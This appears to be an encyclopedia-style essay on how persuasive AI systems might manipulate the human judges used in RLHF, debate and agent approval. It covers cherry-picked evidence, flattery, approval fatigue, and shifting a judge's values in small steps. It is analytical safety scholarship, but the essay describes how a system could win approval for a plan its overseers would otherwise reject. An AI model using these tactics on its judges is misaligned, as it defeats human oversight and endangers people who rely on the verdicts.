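# Manipulation of Human Judges by Persuasive AI

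## The human judge in AI oversight

AI developers rely on people to evaluate their systems' outputs. For example, a contractor compares two chatbot answers and picks one, or a programmer reads a coding agent's proposed command and approves it. Such a person is a *judge*, and the decision they record is a *verdict*. The *oversight process* is the whole procedure by which the judge receives material about an output and reaches a verdict.

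Developers use human judges' verdicts to train AI systems and to decide whether to approve them. A system can earn a favourable verdict by doing better work, but a sufficiently persuasive one might also earn it by changing what the judge believes, wants or looks at. It can do this by giving the judge good reasons or through manipulation, which is roughly persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning.

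### Where verdicts enter

Human verdicts owe their central place in AI development to a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people supply it through comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, and marked the clip they preferred. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. If it assigns total rewards R₁ and R₂ to two clips, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is

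$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the reward model assigns two behaviors equal rewards, it predicts that a human judge is equally likely to prefer either one. If the rewards differ by one point, it predicts about a 73% chance that the judge will prefer the higher-scoring behavior. The agent was trained to raise its predicted reward. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, so for most of its training the agent's reward came from a model fitted to past human judgments, and that model would keep rewarding whatever the contractors had preferred.

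*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step recipe for language models: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. This method, RLHF, is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Human judgments therefore matter most where no automatic check exists, which is also where judges have the least help in telling whether an answer is good or merely persuasive. Companies still pay for these judgments. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical document accompanying the model's release,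 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work for the company's crowd workers.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training, from online RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons during training. In online RLHF, people judge the outputs of a system that earlier judgments have already shaped, so anything the system has learned about pleasing judges can influence the new judgments.

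Human verdicts also decide what agents may do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked for approval before running a command or modifying a file. People tired of this and stopped paying close attention, a problem the company calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most prompts are presumably harmless, so the 97% is weak evidence of inattention by itself. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to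 about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. Still, they got worse at judging over a single session, even though nobody was trying to persuade them. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made it the default reviewer on most of its non-enterprise plans, but advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

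Oversight is hardest when a system is more capable than its judge. A person who cannot follow a proof or audit a large codebase cannot directly tell whether the work is right. Researchers call methods meant to close this gap *scalable oversight*. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes their shared aim as enabling weaker overseers to supervise stronger systems, if necessary in stages, with each approved system becoming the trusted overseer of the next. In the paper's model, every stage must succeed for the whole process to succeed, so one wrong verdict at an early stage is enough to make it fail.

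Three arrangements recur in this literature.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called *debate*. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Both systems are trained to win, and the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

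In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer before the judge. Comparing it with debate shows what an opponent adds. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a version with human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The consultant defended an assigned position that was correct half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced *iterated amplification*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to reproduce the combined answer by itself, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

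Other proposals narrow the channel between AI and judge, so that the judge sees only inputs from a small, finite set (low-bandwidth oversight).

### The fixed judge

These procedures differ a good deal, but they all assume that the judge is the same kind of judge at the end as at the start.

In their 2017 work on preferences, Christiano and colleagues measured their agents' success quantitatively by assuming that a single reward function generates all of a person's preferences. They allowed for error by building in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, but they did not allow for the person's preferences changing over time.

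In the theory of debate, the judge is a function H that takes a question q, a statement x from one debater and a reply y from the other, and returns a verdict H(q, x, y). The debaters' statements are inputs to H and cannot change H itself. In their first experiment, Irving and colleagues also treated the judge as fixed while the debaters looked for their best moves. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of a handwritten digit.

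The assumption matters even more for amplification, because no outside standard exists. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the objective is implicit in how the person coordinates the copies of the model. If that person's priorities shift along the way, the objective shifts too, and nothing in the procedure detects the change. Their experiments could not test this because a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human, a simplification they acknowledged. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, mentions in a footnote one odd way the person could become a target. A model that chooses outputs for their consequences might make its answers simpler, and so less useful, to make the human who consults it easier to predict.

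Assuming that the judge's standards stay fixed is nearly harmless when the judge is rating two-second clips of a simulated robot. It is riskier when the judge spends an hour reading arguments from a fluent system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives the judge a changeable "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates an event, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward function becomes R_θ, so the same action with the same result can earn different rewards under θ and θ′. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to the other. A developer who ignores this may unintentionally reward the system for changing θ so that the judge rates it more highly.

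### Three ways to change one verdict

For oversight, θ is too coarse because it represents both a corrected factual error and a shift in someone's priorities, which call for different responses.

Suppose a judge must approve or reject a plan written by an AI system. Two safety checks gave the plan 70 and 10, so its safety score is their mean, 40. Its usefulness score is 80. The judge gives safety a weight of 0.7 and usefulness 0.3, and approves any plan that scores at least 60. This plan scores 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52, so the judge rejects it. The AI system could get approval by improving the plan or by changing one thing about the judge, such as the weight the judge gives to safety.

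| What changes | Safety score the judge uses | Weight on safety | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0.7 | 52 | Reject |
| Belief | 55 | 0.7 | 62.5 | Approve |
| Values | 40 | 0.4 | 64 | Approve |
| Attention | 70 (first check only) | 0.7 | 73 | Approve |

Suppose the AI argues that the second check was too harsh, and the judge comes to believe that the plan's safety is really 55. The judge has changed a factual belief. The change may be an improvement if the check was too harsh, and someone could in principle find out whether it was.

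In the next row, the judge still rates the plan's safety at 40 but now cares less about safety. This is *value change*, a change in what the judge wants or how much weight they give to different goods. Rerunning the safety checks will not settle whether the new weight is a mistake. Persuading the judge to lower the pass mark from 60 to 50 would also get the plan through, and it counts as value change because it alters what the judge is willing to accept.

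*Attention steering*, in the last row, means influencing which evidence or questions the judge examines. The AI opens its summary with the first check, and the judge never gets to the second. The judge ends up with a wrong figure for safety, but there may be no false statement to correct. The same thing happened on a small scale in the digit experiment. The debaters could reveal only true pixels, yet the dishonest one sometimes won by choosing them well. Irving and colleagues found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

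All three routes end with the judge approving the plan, so the verdict alone is not enough to tell which route the judge took, or whether the plan simply got better. A numerical score would not be enough either. A total of 62.5 could come from a judge who believes safety is 55 and keeps the weight at 0.7, from one who believes safety is 40 and has let the weight fall to about 0.44, or from one who saw both checks but gave three times as much attention to the first as to the second.

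Ordinary training data doesn't record why a judge preferred one output to another. For each comparison, the database that Christiano and colleagues used stored two clips and which one the person preferred. A reward model fitted to such data treats a preference that resulted from the judge being distracted the same as one that resulted from good work.

Measuring a judge's views before and after helps, up to a point. Rahman and colleagues had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false and rate their confidence, both before and after hearing from the AI. This shows whether people's views shifted and whether they moved towards the truth. But the claims were factual, so the study measured only beliefs and could not have detected that a judge had come to care less about safety.

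### Early statements of the worry

The two 2018 proposals for overseeing stronger systems both included warnings about the judge. In the amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues warned about proxies such as user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and might track long-term benefit to society reasonably well. They cautioned that an agent trained to maximise it might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. They presented this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

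"AI Safety via Debate" includes a section on reasons to worry, several of which concern people. One is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Irving and colleagues expected skilled debaters to learn to influence this bias, which would help if reducing it is easier than amplifying it and hurt otherwise. They also considered a misaligned system that talks a human into something dangerous through text alone. They proposed keeping statements short, so that such an attempt would take many statements and the opponent could point it out. They conceded that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They thought it would be worse to fix this by rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the two could then collude on consistent lies.

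Most of this is about false belief. "AI Safety via Debate" also touches on values, but there the concern is that judges may not change enough. It grants that it is easy to be sceptical about debate on complex moral questions, and asks whether argument can move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments" at all. So even in that paper, the ideal judge was not quite one who never changes. One experiment it suggests is to pick a subject on which people answering alone are prone to bias, and see whether a debate of two or three steps changes the level of bias.

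In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) focused on the judge. They suggested that debate would remove biases and extend the judge's reasoning if the judge were above some threshold of ability, but that below it, a debater's best strategy would be to exploit the judge's weaknesses and win with convincing but wrong arguments. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on, and they admitted that the threshold itself was only an intuition.

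Language models in 2019 were too weak for real debates, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played all the parts. Their own informal attempts gave mixed results. In one game, two people argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge, who could not see the picture, got a single pixel from each. The honest debater won most of the time, though Irving and Askell could not tell whether that would carry over to AI debaters. In a debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, the judge, a layperson who was present throughout, sided with the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not know to correct the mistake. Letting the judge ask questions throughout fixed the problem in a second debate. In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), its announcement of the paper, OpenAI said it planned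 to hire social scientists to work on such problems full time.

Irving and Askell posed seven questions for social scientists, among them how skilled people are as judges by default, whether good judges can be distinguished from bad ones, whether training helps, and whether teams do better than individuals. The questions concern how to find, train and pool skill at judging before the debates begin. None of them covers whether judging a few hundred debates changes the judge.

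## Persuasion, rational and manipulative

A judge who changes their mind after reading an AI system's argument may have learned something or may have been manipulated. Telling the two apart requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

*Persuasion* here means any attempt to change someone's mind through communication. *Rational persuasion* works by giving reasons the person can inspect and reject. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often describe rational persuasion as using honest, rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding.

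That contrast works well for a con artist and less well for some of the things an AI system might do to win approval for a plan:

1. To make the plan look safe, the system describes only the tests it passed. Every statement is true.
2. The system gives 200 reasons to approve the plan, and the judge has time to check ten.
3. A coin flip decides which of two plans the system will recommend. It then makes the strongest honest case for that plan. (Researchers have run a version of this with real people.)
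4. The system praises the judge's insight. The judge recognises the flattery and enjoys it.
5. In training, people gave higher ratings to confident answers, including wrong ones. The system now sounds confident about everything, though it has no goal of misleading anyone.

### What philosophers count as manipulation

Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

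Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Noggle points out that this is too narrow, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. A looser reading counts any non-rational influence, including graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of testimony, since people often accept what a credible source tells them without deliberating, which hardly seems manipulative. The looser reading covers flattery and the confident style, since neither is a reason to approve the plan, but it misses the selected test results, because the judge reasons well from the evidence provided.

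Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Noggle treats this as a version of the view that manipulation bypasses reason. The definition covers the selected test results, because the judge does not know that other tests exist. But it leaves out peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss and which most people would call manipulative. Klenk gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which may make buyers feel at home even if they know exactly what the agent is doing.

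Klenk also objects on practical grounds that if manipulation has to be hidden, then exposing it ends it, and the burden of spotting it falls on the victim. An AI developer could then deal with flattery by adding a warning label, even if judges kept overrating flattering answers.

The trickery account extends the idea of deception beyond false beliefs. In a version Noggle defended in 1996, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice.

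This account suits oversight well, because it covers beliefs and attention as well as what the judge wants. It is hardest to apply to values, because saying that a judge was wrong to lower the weight on safety from 0.7 to 0.4 requires some idea of the right weight. Supporters of the account also disagree about whether the influencer must regard the new belief or desire as faulty, or whether it must actually be faulty. On the first view, a persuader who sincerely spreads a falsehood is not manipulating anyone.

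Pressure means making it worse for someone to refuse, without going as far as coercion. An early example is a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. A coding agent that resubmitted a rejected command until the user gave in would be doing something similar. None of the five cases involves much pressure, and most philosophers who write about pressure see it as only one form of manipulation.

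Several philosophers have tried to say what trickery and pressure have in common. Noggle's more recent answer is that both induce mistakes, in which people either adopt a faulty mental state or act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and that cases only resemble the clearest examples to a greater or lesser degree. On Klenk's *indifference account*, influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective but the influencer did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. A fraudster who would use the truth if it worked better is still a manipulator on this account.

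### Definitions written for AI

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wanted to cover manipulation that a system's designers never intended. They described four axes along which definitions of manipulation can differ (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but did not settle on a definition.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues make this more precise with causal influence diagrams, graphs that link a system's decisions, the relevant variables in its environment and the utility it is trained to increase. The system has an incentive to control a variable if a path runs from its actions to its utility through that variable. When the reward comes from human verdicts, one such path runs through the judge's state of mind. A system can have this incentive without acting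 on it, since training may never have produced a way to do so.

*Intent* is meant to pick out systems that reliably act on an incentive to manipulate. A system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues cite one formal test under which, roughly, a system intended an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better.

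*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. One proposed test for *harm* is whether the person would have been better off on balance without the system's action. Applying it requires a view of how the person would have changed anyway and which changes are bad. The test also fits oversight awkwardly, because a judge who wrongly approves a dangerous plan may lose nothing personally while the people who rely on the verdict are harmed.

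El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulative outputs rather than manipulative systems. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to influence what people do, believe or prefer.
- It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
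- It is likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

Nothing in this requires the system to want anything.

They also map six groups of mechanisms by which AI systems persuade, and rank them by how likely each is to do harm. Deception and openly manipulative strategies, such as gaslighting and fearmongering, rank highest. Building trust and rapport, seeming human, and altering the choice environment are in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, because tailoring a good argument to its reader does not make it worse. Two of the test cases appear by name: flattery under trust and rapport, and cherry-picking under the choice environment. The 200 claims come closest to a footnote, where they say that arguing in technical language the audience cannot understand is manipulation masked as rational persuasion.

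Evaluators can use a list of mechanisms to know what to look for, but the same words can be manipulative in one conversation and harmless in another. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

Counting suspicious phrases is also an unreliable way to judge how much a model influences people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they told it to use manipulative cues, and in another they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its responses contained a cue in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Both versions influenced people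 more than one-sided information cards did on most measures, but the two did not differ significantly. In the finance and health studies, the instruction to use cues did make a difference on some measures.

One possible explanation is that the cues add little to ordinary one-sided argument about policy. Another is that the less manipulative version also manipulated people, in ways the researchers didn't count. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency, but not cherry-picking, flattery or sheer volume. The studies measured beliefs, preferences between options, and choices such as signing a petition, so they cannot show whether anyone's values changed.

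### Where the accounts disagree

The main accounts seem to classify the five cases as follows. "Bypassing reason" refers to the looser reading, and "mechanisms" refers to the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues.

| Case | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Indifference | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the passed tests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 200 claims | If the judge gives up checking | No | If the aim is to mislead | If chosen because it works | Probably |
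| Coin flip | No | If the judge doesn't know about the coin | No | Depends why it chose its arguments | Depends what it leaves out |
| Recognised flattery | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Confident style | Yes | No, because unintended | No | Yes | Yes |

When a coin flip decides which plan an AI argues for, it is hard to say whether the persuasion is manipulative. Each argument may be sound, and the judge can inspect all of them. But the best case for one plan naturally leaves out the best case for the other, and El-Sayed and colleagues define cherry-picking as omitting relevant information or sharing it selectively. Courts accept one-sided arguments from lawyers because everyone knows which side a lawyer is on and someone else argues the other side.

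Flattery raises the question of whether awareness is enough to protect the judge. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that when people know they are being influenced, the influence is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they do not. This makes sense for someone who asks an app to nag them about exercise. It is less convincing for a judge, because the other people who rely on the verdict have not assented to the influence.

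Recent definitions of manipulation written for AI are moving away from requiring secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, and describes it as often but not always covert. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists hidden intent, exploited vulnerabilities and personal targeting among its markers of manipulation, but does not require all of them. Both are closer to Cohen's view than to a definition with fixed conditions.

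### Does manipulation need intent?

The confident style is the case that matters most for training, and the accounts disagree about whether it must be intentional to count as manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require intent, as does the trickery account. Akbulut and colleagues build on earlier work by El-Sayed and colleagues but restore the intent requirement, defining manipulation as *deliberately* bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason.

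The requirement of intent is doubtful even for humans. Noggle discusses an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, in which Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, making them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously intend this, yet her behaviour still seems manipulative. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get one's way and being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation.

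A trained model makes the problem worse, because selection can produce misleading behavior that nobody planned. Klenk describes a website owner who uses software to test several designs and automatically adopt whichever sells most. The winning design may mislead customers, although neither the owner nor the software aimed to do so. Training on human ratings can work similarly. If raters prefer confident answers, training makes confident answers more common, whether or not anything in the model represents the fact that confidence misleads. Carroll and colleagues suggest, without presenting evidence, that this may be why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong.

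Intent is also hard to measure. Formal tests usually need access to a system's goals and its model of the world, which are mostly implicit in language models. Researchers do not agree on how to find them, or on how much planning should count. If the definition of manipulation required intent, an evaluator could have clear evidence that a system's style was misleading judges and still be unable to say whether the system was manipulating them.

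The opposing view has some merit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead anyone, and that the case for worrying about scheming AI is "intrinsically intentional". It also concedes that models' beliefs are unstable and depend far more on context than those of humans or animals. Intent does help predict what a system will do next. If someone blocks one way of misleading the judge, a system that plans to mislead may look for another, whereas one with a bad habit probably will not. That is a good reason to investigate intent, but the judge's verdict is equally wrong in either case.

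The more serious objection to dropping intent is that the concept of manipulation becomes too broad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that tries random actions in training and once happens to do something covert and harmful that its objective would reward. Calling this manipulation seems wrong, because it was an accident. They also criticise proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulative. Under these proposals, a maths tutor that chooses exercises to improve a student's understanding would be a manipulator, but it would be useless if it stopped trying to influence the student.

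Work on deception provides part of the answer. *AI Deception* (2023), by Park and colleagues, counts a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in a way that promotes some outcome connected with its training or functioning. Producing those beliefs need not be the system's goal. This definition excludes one-off accidents but still covers the confident style.

It does not rule out the maths tutor, or help much with Klenk's indifference account. That account doesn't need intent if we look at the function a method of influence serves. For instance, a recommender system that shows a video because it holds people's attention is not showing it to give them reasons. But Klenk acknowledges a risk that all generative AI will then count as manipulative. The risk is obvious for a model trained on human ratings, since training favoured both its good and its bad answers because people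 approved of them. Klenk suggests comparing the system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A large difference would be a sign of manipulation. This test is sensible in principle, but someone has to know what the better answer would have looked like, and the judge often doesn't.

### A working definition

From here on, *manipulation* means persuasion that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, whether or not anyone intended it. The "attempt" in persuasion can come from a person, from an instruction to the system, or from training that favoured certain outputs for their effect on judges. A random output that misleads someone once is therefore not manipulation, and neither is an answer that training favoured because judges could see it was right. Persuasion can change beliefs, values or attention, but the definition leaves open which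 changes of values are legitimate.

On this definition, describing only the passed tests is manipulation, because it leads the judge, through sound reasoning, to a conclusion that the full evidence would not support. The confident style is manipulation whenever the judge approves because of the tone and would not have approved based on the content alone.

The other cases depend on details that an outside observer may not be able to see. A judge who checks ten of the 200 claims at random, finds them all correct and trusts the rest is reasoning sensibly. A judge who approves the plan because 200 is an impressive number is not, but both record the same verdict.

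In the coin-flip case, much depends on whether the judge knows that the system was assigned its side. A judge who knows can allow for that, but one who doesn't may treat the recommendation as evidence, even though the coin flip alone determined it. Flattery that the judge recognises is still manipulation if it raises the judge's rating, but a judge who enjoys the flattery may struggle to tell whether it did.

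The definition also leaves open whether imitation counts as manipulation. Language models learn from novels and internet text that contain plenty of manipulation, and they may reproduce it even if their training never rewarded its effect on a judge.

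## Changing what the judge values

Suppose an AI system has persuaded the judge in the earlier example to lower the weight they put on safety from 0.7 to 0.4. The judge approves a plan they would once have rejected, and a colleague asks whether that was a mistake. The judge scores the plan again using the only weights they now have and gets 64, so by those weights the approval was correct.

A change in a judge's values can be harder to correct than a false belief. A judge with a wrong figure for a plan's safety still cares about safety and would want to know the right one, but a judge who has been persuaded to care less about safety may have no interest in checking. They may even remember the conversation that changed their mind and be grateful for it.

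A 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues on changing reward functions gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her and supports her habit of eating badly. Alice ends up content and endorses what the assistant did, though her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying.

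Part of the change in Alice may have been in her beliefs, if she now thinks fast food is less harmful than it is. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, discusses a stronger view, that people's underlying preferences never change. Someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only their body has changed. If all value change were like this, a colleague could review an altered verdict by asking which facts had changed. Pettigrew doubts that all value change is like this. When someone who wanted to stay child-free adopts a child and comes to prefer being a parent, it is hard to name one thing they wanted throughout.

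### Values that change with experience

Philosophers have mostly studied value change through large decisions like that one. The central work, L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes two effects that a new experience can have. It can teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, and it can change their core preferences or goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first effect with durian, a fruit whose taste, and whose value to the eater, no description can convey. Falling in love for the first time can have both effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

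It is hard for people to use their own values to decide whether to have an experience that would change those values. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child would choose differently based on their current values than on the values they would have as a parent. They also can't fully know in advance what being a parent would be like.

Judging AI outputs for a week is more like joining the police than becoming a parent. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person who values self-direction joins the police, knowing that recruits nearly always adjust to the values of their workplace. The recruit gradually becomes more conformist, though no single day makes much difference and nobody has to deceive them. Judges' standards may drift in a similar way even if nobody manipulates them.

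Forbidding all changes to a judge's values would be a mistake. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work to acquire a value they don't yet have, such as a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student knows they can't yet fully see why the music is worth the effort. Callard argues that acting on a reason you only partly understand can still be rational. Someone learning to review medical research may be in the same position. At first they enforce the rules on patient consent because their teachers take those rules seriously, and later they come to care about consent themselves, which couldn't happen if their values had been fixed on the first day.

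### Testing whether a change is legitimate

A developer therefore needs a way to tell a legitimate change of values from an illegitimate one. The easiest test is to ask the judge afterwards whether they are glad of the change.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman that shows what is wrong with this. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. At present she much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that she would not swap them for the healthy child she might have had. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but that still seems a bad reason to conceive now.

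Perhaps the judge should reflect first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. On their test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no biases or errors of reasoning. The test is hypothetical, so the nudger only has to work out what the person would say.

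Paul and Sunstein pointed out that this fails when the nudge changes the person's values. A government might nudge someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting, and that person might come to love the child and be glad of the nudge. More evidence and more time to think wouldn't change that, because loving one's child is neither a bias nor an error. Yet the nudge seems illegitimate, because the government steered this person towards a goal they did not have, knowing that the nudge would lead them to adopt it.

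Idealised reflection also requires someone to decide what counts as an error. Pettigrew considers a worker who cares very little about their distant future, pays £140 a month into a pension and is nudged towards paying £200. Whether the worker would approve of the nudge on reflection depends on whether that attitude to the future is irrational, and theorists disagree about this. Anyone predicting what a judge would think on reflection faces the same difficulty with the judge's attitude to risk.

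In another version of reflection, people consider which values they would prefer to have. But Pettigrew notes that these second-order preferences often change along with the first-order ones, as when the new parent comes to like being someone who puts their child first.

If the judge is unreliable after being altered, the developer could instead ask beforehand whether the judge approves of the change. This gives the right answer about the reluctant parent, but it can approve changes that turn out badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, which his present values favour. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An assistant that relied only on his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

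A stricter rule would require approval both before and after the change. It rejects all three cases, since the poet objects afterwards and the other two object beforehand. But a patient persuader can get round it in small steps. A judge who would refuse to lower the weight on safety from 0.7 to 0.4 may see nothing wrong with lowering it to 0.69, either before or after the change, and thirty such steps would bring it to 0.4.

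It may be better to assess a change in values by how it came about. One possible test is whether it resulted from rational persuasion, but this would exclude a parent's love for a new child, which comes from a bond rather than an argument and which few people would call illegitimate.

A fair process can also change a judge's values for the worse. A judge who hears a hundred honest, balanced debates, each about whether a particular safety rule is too strict, may come to think of safety rules mainly as obstacles. Whoever chose the topics probably influenced the judge more than any debater did. Callard's account suggests a further condition, that people should be working towards the new value themselves, but cult recruits often do that too.

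In oversight, it also matters who gains from a change in the judge's values. A music teacher gains little from a student's new love of Brahms, but an AI system that persuades a judge to give safety less weight gets its plan approved. That gain is a good reason not to let the system be the judge's only source of arguments about how much weight safety should get, even though it doesn't prove that the new weight is wrong.

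### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew's own approach is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves who have to make decisions together. Each self has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much that self values it. The present self chooses using a weighted average of these functions. For the adoption decision, the average includes the future self who would exist if the person adopted. In a short summary, *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew compares the reason for including other selves to a moral duty. Future selves count because the decision affects them, and past selves may count because their sacrifices put the person where they are now.

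This is a sensible way to make one's own decisions, but it would be risky as a rule for AI systems that can influence people. Suppose leaving a judge alone produces a result worth 5 to them. Changing their values produces one worth 2 to the original judge and 9 to the altered one. If the altered judge's share of the weight is w, the average for changing them is

$$2(1 - w) + 9w = 2 + 7w$$

This is more than 5 whenever w is above 3/7, or about 0.43, so equal weights favour changing the judge. A low weight gives limited protection, because the system could look for values that are very easy to satisfy. With w at 0.1, it would need to instil values by which the result was worth more than 32. The altered judge's 9 also may not be on the same scale as the original judge's 5.

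The reasons for giving weight to a person's future self also apply less well to a judge. Someone who adopts a child has to live as the parent they become, but when a judge approves a dangerous plan, other people have to live with the consequences. Those people have reason to object if a change in the judge's values counts in the plan's favour.

### The corrupted overseer

Some writers on AI safety came to the same problem through engineering. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes on the forum LessWrong, discussed it in two posts from December 2018, which are listed on the forum's index page *Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems tend to behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, and an adversary can search for inputs that make them fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different.

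For example, someone playing a computer game on a very powerful machine might discover that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it all right to shut the game down? What if the player saves it first, but never plans to resume it? Dai thought gut feelings would be a poor guide here, because people formed them in much more ordinary circumstances. Leaving the game running forever to be safe might also be wrong, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

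Dai described two ways in which AI could corrupt people's values. The first requires no ill intent. A system might put people in new situations faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them options as hard to resist as an addictive game. If people asked it for help with ethics, it might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Even a system trying to find out what people most wanted could, in effect, be searching for inputs on which their values failed.

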